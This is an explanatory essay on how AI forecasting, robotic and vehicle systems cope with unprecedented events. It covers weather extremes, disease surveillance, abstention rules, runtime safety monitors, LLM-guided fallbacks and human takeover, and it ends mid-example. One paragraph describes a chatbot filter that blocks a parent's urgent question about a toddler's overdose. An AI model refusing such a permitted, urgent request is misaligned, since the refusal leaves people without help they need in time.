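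*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes that an event with no precedent in one place may have many precedents in a global model's training data. Sun and colleagues call such an event a regional gray swan. A *global* gray swan is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the data, so a model cannot rely on translocation to forecast it. The cyclone experiment that removed all strong storms from the training data is the closest test of this case.

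### Records for heat, cold and wind

Individual storms may not be typical, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every local record in a year for *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. A point on the map set a record when it was hotter, colder or windier than it had been in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. A single heatwave can account for many heat records because it covers many neighbouring points.

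The study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time (the interval between a forecast and the weather it predicts). The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

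Two studies from October 2026 dispute this. They point out that the three AI models each give one forecast and were trained to keep the average squared error small, which works best when they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be 37°C or 43°C, and the record is 41°C. A model would predict the average, 40°C, which is below the record, even if it had correctly captured the even chance of breaking it. HRES simulates one possible future, so it would predict either 37°C or 43°C, and 43°C would be a record.

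Zhang and colleagues had partly allowed for this by shifting each model's forecasts up and down by various amounts and comparing the trade-off between missed records and false alarms. HRES still did better than GraphCast. But each shift was the same for every day of the month at a given place, so it could not restore information about which days were most uncertain.

Ensembles allow a fairer comparison. An ensemble is a set of forecasts of different possible futures, and the share of forecasts above the record gives the probability of breaking it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. It also tests the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction.

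| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Observed records per forecast record, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The range in the first column covers different lead times, and the ideal value in the second is 1. Much of the physics ensemble's disadvantage came from its members being too similar. The correction reduced the ensemble's misses to the AI models' level but made it predict too many records. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). On this measure, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the uncorrected physics ensemble at three days, and the corrected ensemble was 14% better.

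Wessel and colleagues also defined records relative to the years up to 2017, but WeatherNext 2's training data ran to 2021, so some of those records may not have been new to it. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) defined records relative to the years up to 2021, then raised the threshold in steps to test whether the AI models' advantage would disappear for more extreme events. Four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at almost every step. As the threshold rose, their advantage grew on heat but shrank on wind.

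Part of the growing advantage on heat arose because the physics ensemble predicted too many extreme records, but Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few. The studies may disagree because they mainly checked forecasts against different reconstructions of the weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that changing the reconstruction can reverse the ranking of two models.

The ensemble results are strong evidence against the claim that AI models generally fail when a local record is broken. They are compatible with the cyclone experiment because all three studies define records locally. A temperature that London has never had in July may be common in Seville, so translocation could explain much of the models' success.

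### Hurricane forecasts

So far in 2026, Google DeepMind's hurricane model has forecast storm tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Michigan Public (2025) reported that when models disagreed about where Hurricane Melissa would go in 2025, DeepMind's model correctly forecast the storm's path and its Category 5 strength. Melissa hit Jamaica with winds of 185 miles per hour.

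*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that forecasts tropical cyclones. Global weather data averages over squares about 28 km wide, which makes the strongest winds look weaker than they were, so the team also trained the model on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its average error in position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It was also better at predicting when a storm would rapidly strengthen. Correct predictions made up half of the total of correct predictions, missed events and false alarms, compared with just under 30% for the leading operational models.

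Melissa was rare, but the database contains other Category 5 storms, and the team retrained the model for each test year on data up to the previous December. The result therefore fits the finding that models can forecast extremes when their training data includes similar ones. It does not show how well the model would forecast a cyclone stronger than any on record.

General-purpose models without the cyclone database still have trouble predicting storm strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, another DeepMind model, on storms from 2025. FGN forecast tracks better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, but it underestimated peak winds more than the ensemble did.

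A storm can also be unusual in its path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the rare tracks that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Generating extremes that have not happened

If the record contains too few extremes, researchers can try to make some. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022, and looked for a small change in the weather two days earlier that would have sent it into the US East Coast, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Their program searched for the change that minimised

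*J = (storm strength at the target − desired strength)² + a × size of the change + b × size of the jump in the first hour*

The second term keeps the starting weather close to what actually happened, and the third suppresses unrealistic noise. The program used NeuralGCM, which is part physics model and part neural network, to calculate how each adjustment to the starting weather would affect *J*. It then made the adjustments that reduced *J* and repeated this 1,000 times.

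In the altered forecast, Fiona turned west and reached a pressure of 919 hPa off the mid-Atlantic coast, well below Sandy's 940 hPa. When the researchers made the penalty on changes five times as large, the pressure was about the same as Sandy's. The model was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and it estimated the real Fiona's pressure at 985 to 990 hPa for much of the period when it was actually 930 to 935 hPa.

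The method also does not show how likely such a storm is. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced a storm like it, and the storm required a mass of cold air close to the limit of local records. The method is therefore more useful for testing an evacuation plan than for estimating how often the plan will be needed.

Generating a storm is also easier than predicting one. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model trained without 96 of the most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. It still generated storms in the excluded range. But it was instructed to produce an extreme storm, while a forecasting model has to infer that one is coming.

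η-learning, a method from MIT, makes a similar assumption explicit. The user specifies how often extreme values should occur, and training pushes the model's output towards that pattern (Antipov, 2026, *Потопы, крах рынков и аномальные ливни*). With only half a year of detailed US rainfall data, the method came close to the statistics of a 25-year record, but its squared error was 8% larger. If the specified pattern is wrong, the generated extremes will be wrong too. The method also does not guarantee that the extremes will have a realistic place, time or cause.

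Another approach simulates extreme events with a physics-based model and uses AI only to guide it. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025), Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues ran 400 simulations of a summer in a simplified climate model. At intervals, an AI model forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave. The program copied those and stopped the less promising ones, keeping track of the copies so that it could still calculate how rare each heatwave was. This produced very rare heatwaves with about a hundredth of the usual computation. The AI model alone gave the wrong frequency even for heatwaves expected about once a decade, but it was good enough to choose which simulations to continue.

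Zhang and colleagues suggest adding such simulated extremes to a forecasting model's training data. The model would then no longer need to extrapolate, but it would learn any errors in the simulation.

### Signs of an approaching tipping point

Some systems change abruptly after a long period of gradual pressure, as when a lake turns from clear to murky. A system that has never done this has no past examples to learn from, but many different systems behave similarly as they approach such a tipping point, because they recover more slowly from small disturbances. In a simple model, the distance *x* from the normal state changes from one day to the next according to

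*xₜ₊₁ = r xₜ + random disturbance*

where *r* is the share of a disturbance that remains a day later. If the disturbances have variance *s²*, the variance of *x* is *s²*/(1 − *r²*). As *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that variance grows from 1.33 to 5.26 times *s²*, even though the disturbances themselves are no larger. Growing fluctuations that take longer to fade can therefore be a warning, whatever the system is.

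In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise such patterns in thousands of simulated systems, then tested it on real ones, including ancient climate records. In a 2023 paper, Miguel Liu-Schiaffini, Anima Anandkumar and colleagues at Caltech presented a model that learned only from a system's behaviour before the tipping point. It gave a warning when its own forecasts violated known physical constraints by more than a threshold set by conformal prediction. Caltech's October 2026 announcement, *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI*, describes key steps towards models that can predict irreversible shifts in the climate and other systems.

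General warning signs can still mislead. Fluctuations also grow when disturbances get larger, even when no tipping point is near. A single large shock can push a system past a tipping point before any slowing appears. A method that checks physical constraints requires someone to know which constraints apply.

### Flu searches in a pandemic

Disease surveillance has no equivalent of the equations of motion, because its data depends on how people behave. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used 45 search terms to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google chose the terms because their popularity had matched official figures in previous years.

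In 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus spread in spring and summer, outside the usual season. Samantha Cook and colleagues later found that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too low during the pandemic and had a correlation of only 0.29 with official figures that summer. People were searching for different things, and the original model relied heavily on terms for the complications of flu. This was concept shift, because the same searches now corresponded to a different amount of illness.

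Google revised the Flu Trends model in September 2009, and the new version had a correlation of 0.95 for the same summer. But the revision used data from the pandemic's first months, so the model's ability to fit the new pattern afterwards doesn't show that it could have anticipated it. David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that Flu Trends had later made the opposite error, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

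### What automated systems noticed of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, a system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans online reports for signs of disease, issued an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. It rated the alert three out of five for importance. ProMED, a mailing list run by human experts, published a more detailed warning less than an hour later. The Canadian company BlueDot, which also uses software to scan reports, detected the outbreak on 31 December.

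These systems were fast, but they depended on people noticing something first. Doctors in Wuhan had reported unusual cases to the authorities several days earlier, and notices from the city's health commission were circulating online by 30 December. The software needed no data on the new virus, because people already used the phrase "pneumonia of unknown cause" for new diseases. It could not have found an outbreak that nobody had written about. Hospital sepsis alerts reacted to patients directly, but they had no label for a new disease.

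### Sequencing without a list

A standard PCR test looks for genetic sequences that its designers chose in advance, so it can miss a pathogen they didn't include. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Chinese researchers used it to obtain the first published genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, from a patient admitted to a Wuhan hospital on 26 December 2019.

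In 2021 a group including Kevin Esvelt of MIT proposed a "nucleic acid observatory" that would regularly sequence wastewater and look for any sequence that kept growing exponentially, whether or not anyone recognised it. Suppose a laboratory reads a billion fragments a week, and a new virus contributes one fragment in the first week and doubles every week. After two weeks it contributes four, which could easily be chance. After seven weeks it contributes 128 and the steady doubling is easy to see, but infections have also increased 128-fold. If the laboratory read ten times as many fragments, it would reach the same count about 3.3 weeks earlier.

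By 2025 the non-profit SecureBio was sequencing wastewater from several US cities on this principle and collecting nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston. The UK Health Security Agency's mSCAPE programme was testing the use of metagenomic data from hospital patients for public-health surveillance.

Looking for growing sequences relies on an assumption about how a dangerous pathogen would spread, instead of a list of known pathogens. A pathogen that spread slowly, or left little genetic material in wastewater, could go unnoticed for a long time. The search would also produce false alarms. Among many thousands of sequences, some will grow by chance and others for harmless reasons, such as a plant virus arriving with a seasonal vegetable. Someone then has to find out what each flagged sequence belongs to and whether it is making anyone ill.

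## What a system can do by itself when it meets something unfamiliar

A laboratory can spend days identifying an unknown sequence in wastewater, but a car that detects an unfamiliar object in its lane has only a second or two to respond, and driving on is also a decision. Whether the car should rely on its usual decision-making process depends on both how unfamiliar the object looks and how much harm each possible mistake could cause.

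### When to abstain

C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's rule, a system should abstain when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of deferring, which can mean asking a person or switching to a more cautious action:

*abstain if (1 − maxᵢ pᵢ) × cost of an error > cost of deferring*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that label *i* is correct. Suppose a car must decide whether an object ahead is a plastic bag or something solid. Braking for a bag has a loss of 10, and hitting something solid has a loss of 1,000. If the model gives "bag" a probability of 0.97, the expected loss is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 for driving on and 0.97 × 10 = 9.7 for braking, so the car should brake. At 0.995, the expected loss is 5 for driving on and 9.95 for braking, so the car should drive on. The two options break even at about 0.99. If the probabilities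 are right, no other rule has a lower average loss.

On unfamiliar inputs, the probabilities can be badly wrong. The cat-and-dog classifier described earlier gave an airplane a 0.999 probability of being a cat. If the car's model gave an unfamiliar solid object a 0.999 probability of being a bag, the rule would set the expected cost of driving on at 1, when the true cost is 1,000. Making the rule more cautious would not help much. To make the car brake for this object, developers would have to raise the cost of an error above 10,000, and the car would then also brake for every bag that the model gave less than a 0.999 probability of being a bag.

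Developers could instead add a probability *n* that the object is of a kind the model doesn't know:

*probability of error = n + (1 − n)(1 − maxᵢ pᵢ)*

With the original costs, the car should then brake whenever *n* is above about 0.9%. But a novelty score is not a probability, and converting it into one requires knowing how common new kinds of object are and what scores they get. Neither can be learned from familiar data. In practice, developers usually set the threshold by its false-alarm rate, which doesn't account for the costs.

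Chow's rule also treats the cost of deferring as fixed. For a car, braking costs far more when a lorry is close behind.

### A simple controller in reserve

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design called Simplex, which engineers now often call runtime assurance. The system normally runs on a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove is safe. Its backup is a simpler, less capable controller that engineers have verified. A monitor watches the system's state and switches to the backup before the complex controller can cause an accident.

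Engineers have to identify the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. They then have to prove that the monitor will switch to that controller before the system leaves those states, whatever the complex controller does between checks.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. Suppose checking and switching can take 0.5 seconds, and the complex controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time. The car could then travel 10.4 m and reach 21.5 m/s, and it would need another 46.2 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch while a stationary obstacle is still at least 56.6 m away. The proof also depends on how strongly the car can brake. On an icy road where it can brake at only 2 m/s², that distance would be 126 m.

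This design helps with novel risks because the monitor needs only the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle. It doesn't have to detect that anything is unfamiliar, and the proof holds however the complex controller responds to a new situation.

The monitor is unreliable if it gets the distance to an obstacle from the same camera and model as the complex controller, because when the model fails to detect the obstacle, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional safety monitors often assume that the output of perception is correct. They consider Simplex valuable but hard to adapt to systems with learned perception, because few simple controllers can work without that perception.

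A separate sensor can solve part of the problem. A laser scanner measures the distance to an object without having to identify it, so it can detect an obstacle that the camera's model missed. But as Ferreira and colleagues note, simple sensors can't check a judgement purely about meaning. For example, a laser scanner can locate a flag on a buoy, but it can't show that the flag means divers are in the water.

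### Why no fallback is safe everywhere

An automated vehicle's main fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the industry's standard for driving automation, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. This fallback assumes that less movement means less risk, according to *When Stopping Fails* (2026).

A car that stops on a railway crossing because it can't identify something further down the road avoids a possible danger but puts itself in a much worse one. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre shouldn't count as "minimal risk" if the vehicle performs it without analysing its surroundings.

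*Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that there is a strong reason for a car stopped in a traffic lane to move to the shoulder or rejoin the traffic. But moving can add to the risk. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over.

Slowing down is less drastic and gives the sensors more time. But on a motorway where traffic moves at 30 m/s, a car that slows to 10 m/s has vehicles approaching from behind at 20 m/s.

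A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a refusal can do harm even though it involves no physical action. If a parent asks what dose is dangerous because their toddler has just swallowed some tablets, a filter that blocks the question for mentioning a dangerous dose wastes time the child may not have. Giving the number of a poison centre would be better, but the chatbot can do this only if its developers thought to include it.

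Forecasters who are unsure of a storm's path can warn a larger area. This also causes harm, because people get hurt in evacuations. The evacuation ahead of Hurricane Rita in Texas in 2005 led to dozens of deaths, including 23 in a fire on a bus carrying nursing-home residents.

A system can also switch to an older method that people understand better. In Wessel and colleagues' tests on heat in 2022, replacing an AI ensemble with a physics-based one whenever a heat record seemed possible would have made a weather service's forecasts worse.

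Choosing well among these actions requires understanding the situation, which is what an unfamiliar input puts in doubt.

### Asking a language model what to do

After a detector flags something unusual, the system still has to judge whether it is dangerous. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026) tests models that interpret images. It calls a scene anomalous if something in it clearly violates expectations for that place, and hazardous if normal interaction with something in it would realistically cause immediate harm.

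Large language models have some knowledge of what is dangerous, even in situations a particular robot has never encountered. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that uses such a model and was tested on a small drone. An object detector describes the camera image in a few words, and a small language model converts the description into a vector. If the vector differs too much from those stored from normal flights, AESOP raises an alarm. The check takes about 0.05 seconds.

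AESOP consults a large language model only after the drone's detector flags something unfamiliar. The model then decides whether the drone should carry on or use one of several prepared fallbacks. In one test, the detector reacted to a keyboard on the ground, and the language model correctly let the landing continue. When another drone was already on the landing spot, the model sent the arriving drone elsewhere.

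A moving drone can't simply wait for the answer. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, took 18.9 seconds on average, and the older GPT-3.5 took 3.1. AESOP therefore plans a path to each fallback in advance, and all the paths share a first stretch long enough to cover the model's response time. The drone follows this stretch while it waits, usually slowing down, so that it can still reach every fallback when the answer arrives. As with Simplex, there is a proof that the drone will reach whichever fallback the model picks, provided the answer comes within the allotted time and the drone's motion matches its equations.

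In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback that the model chose. A planner that ignored the model's response time succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that started planning only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. However, the simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, much faster than GPT-4's measured time of 18.9 seconds. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the drone would travel less than 4 m in 1.5 seconds but 47 m in 18.9 seconds.

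The 100% figure also doesn't measure whether the model chose well. In a separate test with written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones. The language model would have missed about one danger in nine, even after the detector had flagged it.

FORTRESS, the successor to AESOP, does its slow reasoning before any alarm. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), one model looked for possible landing places during normal flight, taking about 6 seconds per query. Another took 4 to 16 seconds to list general kinds of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature". When an alarm came, checking a location against the list took 0.011 seconds and planning a safe path took 1.3 seconds.

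The method relies on new dangers resembling one of the general kinds on the list. It can recognise that a person on a ladder is at risk even if its examples of safe scenes include only ladders. In a room under construction, the best version identified 82% of the dangerous situations that a walking robot encountered and accepted 98% of the safe ones. With a different model for comparing descriptions, the figures were 51% and 82%. A developer would have to choose between models without knowing which would work best on the next hazard.

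In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) directly tested the choice of fallback using 40 harbour scenes photographed from a small research vessel. The scenes showed diver's flags, people in the water, and fires and warning signs that the researchers had added with an image generator. A model could pick one of several numbered paths over open water or hold the vessel's position. At least 11 people judged the options for each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them agreed.

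| Method | Choice acceptable | Choice among the best | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting | 68% | 48% | 16.1 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning setting | 60% | 40% | 6.7 s |
| Always steer to starboard | 50% | 13% | none |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | none |

Holding position, the closest equivalent to stopping a car, was acceptable in fewer than half the scenes. GPT-5 made acceptable choices more often, but 40 scenes are too few to measure the difference precisely. The 95% range was 52% to 80% for GPT-5 and 31% to 60% for holding position. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which might do better.

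The models were better at describing a hazard than at choosing a path. GPT-5's best score was 0.87 out of 1 for recognising the hazard, explaining why it mattered and suggesting a general response. Many of the worst answers concerned diver's flags, which were small and easy to mistake for a buoy. In simulations of the fire scenes, the chosen path left the vessel, on average, 3.5 m further from the fire after a minute but slightly closer after ten seconds.

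Christensen and colleagues limited the model to short, pre-approved movements because of draft rules from the International Maritime Organization, which would require a predefined fallback, notice to the operator, and a way for the operator to take control at any time. The model is meant to keep the vessel safe until the operator takes over.

Cars have less time to respond. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut an image-interpreting model's response time to about half a second, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 15 m, partly by storing the model's numbers less precisely. With one method of doing this, the model detected only 10.6% of the anomalies, so developers need to test the compressed model as well as the original. *Vision and Language* (2026) concludes, however, that the main difficulty in driving is turning a description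 of a scene into safe action, since a planner needs the positions and movements of other road users.

### Whether the whole system becomes safer

Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor as part of the system it protects. They describe three measures from earlier work: how much danger the monitor removes, how much remains, and how often it interrupts the system's normal operation.

Haider and colleagues showed that a detector's AUROC reveals little about this. They trained a simulated robot arm to move a box, then changed the task in five ways, for example by making the box 20 times as heavy or having it slide across the table. The arm caused 198 accidents by dropping the box from a height. The fallback was to freeze the arm. For each accident, the researchers replayed the run repeatedly, freezing the arm earlier each time, until the accident no longer happened.

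Freezing could have prevented 151 of the accidents. With the sliding box, it could have prevented only 27 of 68. The researchers then checked whether three detectors, with average AUROCs of about 0.90, would have raised the alarm early enough. On average, they did so for only 52% to 65% of the preventable accidents. The detectors reacted to the changed task whether or not an accident was coming, and their false-positive rates were 81% to 85%.

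*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) also examined the downsides of acting on an alarm. The researchers saved the state of simulated robot arms at regular intervals and replayed what would have happened with different responses, 128,340 times in all. For one robot, they cautiously estimated that 14 of 66 failed runs had a moment when carrying on would probably still have worked. Allowing a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released its grip if necessary and pulled back, raised this to 34. But on a deliberately weakened version of the same robot, 41 of 87 failures were recoverable with the script, compared with 51 by carrying on.

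They also calculated when it pays to stop a run and start again. The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping is worthwhile is

*f\* = p/(1 − p) × average saving per failure / cost of a false alarm*

where *p* is the share of runs that fail, and costs are in units of one reset. On the first robot, 13.7% of runs failed. A monitor that looked for lack of progress caught 88% of the failures, but on average only after more than half the available time had passed. It saved 0.079 resets per failure, while each false alarm cost 1.24. The break-even rate was therefore 1.0%, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, and using it raised the average cost of completing a task by 28%. Even a perfect detector that identified every failure at the start could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%.

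Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. In 15 comparisons, acting on their alarms never led to lower losses than not intervening at all. The results differ partly because every failed run continued until time ran out, so a score that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC.

But these failures only wasted time. If each one also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm came soon enough to prevent it, the same formula would allow a false-alarm rate of about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using. As in Chow's rule, many more unnecessary stops are acceptable when errors do more harm.

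Monitors have done better where failures were common or serious and a suitable response was ready. Ferreira and colleagues cite tests of an aircraft taxiing system in which monitoring prevented every case of the aircraft leaving the runway. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 18 failures in 40 trials of a real robot packing reels. The monitor detected 15 of the failures with no false alarms, and the robot recovered from 13 of those using predefined actions.

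*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) reports simulated tests of a robot controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Adding a safety layer called LEASH reduced the share of runs that caused harm from 11.23% to zero, while the share that completed the task safely rose slightly, from 78.99% to 80.80%. Each condition had 276 runs, so the true rate of harm with LEASH could still be as high as about 1%.

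## Handing control to people

When a system's usual way of deciding and its fallback are both inadequate, the remaining option is to hand control to a person. This works only if the system detects that it needs help, a person is available and has enough time to respond, and that person can understand a situation that may be new to them too. In the best-documented failure, the system did not request help and the person was not watching.

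### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 m away and going 45 miles per hour. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

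The pedestrian was crossing where there was no crosswalk. People cross roads this way every day, but investigators found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The system first labelled her a vehicle and then changed the label several times. After each change it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's lane. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive.

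The changing labels were evidence that the object was unfamiliar, but the system was not designed to warn the operator about them. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also designed the system to rely on the operator instead of emergency braking in this situation, and had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

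The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works, and criticised Uber for doing too little to counter it. Uber's design depended on the operator noticing rare failures, but a person whose only task is to wait for a rare failure is likely to miss it.

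### Systems that ask late or not at all

Regulators have since written rules for handovers. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that stay in their lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h without driver input. It requires the system to recognise every situation in which it needs to return control, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation in advance. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck.

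Such a list can't include hazards nobody has thought of. The regulation requires the system, in conditions its driving rules don't specify, to limit risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver would. The standard is sensible, but it doesn't give the car a way to detect those conditions.

Even during ordinary lane-keeping, a car's request for the driver to take over can come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars, which issued requests an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lanes. Few drivers relying on those requests could have reacted in time.

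A system that doesn't notice its own failure gives no warning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* examined how drivers responded to 28 kinds of unannounced steering failure. They corrected severe failures quickly but responded later, and less consistently, to mild ones. Doing a secondary listening task delayed them further. The study's lowest estimate was that a driver would leave the road before taking over in about 1 in 100 failures.

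### How long people take

Under the UN regulation, a request for the driver to take over must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and the system must intensify it within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself, but it may not begin this manoeuvre until at least 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m in those 10 seconds. It then needs about another 163 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal upper target for this manoeuvre.

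The system therefore has to keep driving safely for at least 10 seconds in conditions it has just identified as beyond its abilities. This is reasonable for a car approaching roadworks it can detect from far away. If an unfamiliar object appears 100 m ahead, the car would reach it in under 3 seconds at that speed, so it has to brake or swerve by itself.

Ten seconds is longer than drivers took, on average, in most experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). In one study, people braked for an obvious red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, they took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds,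 but they had a 60-second countdown, so the long average doesn't show that they needed that much time.

An average is a poor basis for a safety limit. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning a minority of drivers take far longer than most. If only 1% needed more than 10 seconds, 100,000 requests would produce 1,000 late responses. Martens and Zhang point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that collisions come from these outliers, and that the participants knew they were in an experiment.

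Published takeover times are probably too short for novel hazards. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster if they had experienced a takeover earlier in the experiment. Such practice is less useful when the next hazard is unlike the last. The measurement also ends too early, because a driver can steer or brake before working out what is in the road. Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete at the driver's first conscious input, usually when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel.

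Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have some time to spare in taking over but get worse when they have far too much, partly because a very early request can seem like a false alarm. They propose that cars instead predict how long each driver will need and add a margin. Those predictions would be based on past takeovers, so they would probably be least reliable in a situation that no driver has faced.

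The UN regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The car must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds it must ask the driver to take over. When it makes this request, it must also turn off any entertainment on its own screens. These measures would have helped in Tempe, where the operator was looking away from the road, although a camera can't confirm that a driver understands what they see.

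### When a whole fleet asks at once

Driverless cars have to ask someone elsewhere for help, and this arrangement is spreading. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In July the United Nations (2026) notified the countries and other parties to the agreement that the rules will count as adopted in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

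Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, employs "fleet response" staff who answer queries from its cars' software, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark.

Dark traffic lights were a known risk for these cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats them as four-way stops, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

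More than 1,500 cars got stuck, according to a summary of a March 2026 city hearing by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo's own account doesn't give a number. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo apologised at the hearing but declined to say how many remote staff it had for each car, so outsiders can't reconstruct the queue for remote help.

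In a made-up example, a fleet of 1,000 cars has five remote staff, each of whom can handle one request a minute. On a normal day, the cars ask for help at different times, each once every 500 minutes. That produces two requests a minute, well below the five the staff can answer.

A power cut then makes 500 of the cars ask within ten minutes, or 50 a minute. The queue grows by

*50 − 5 = 45 requests a minute*

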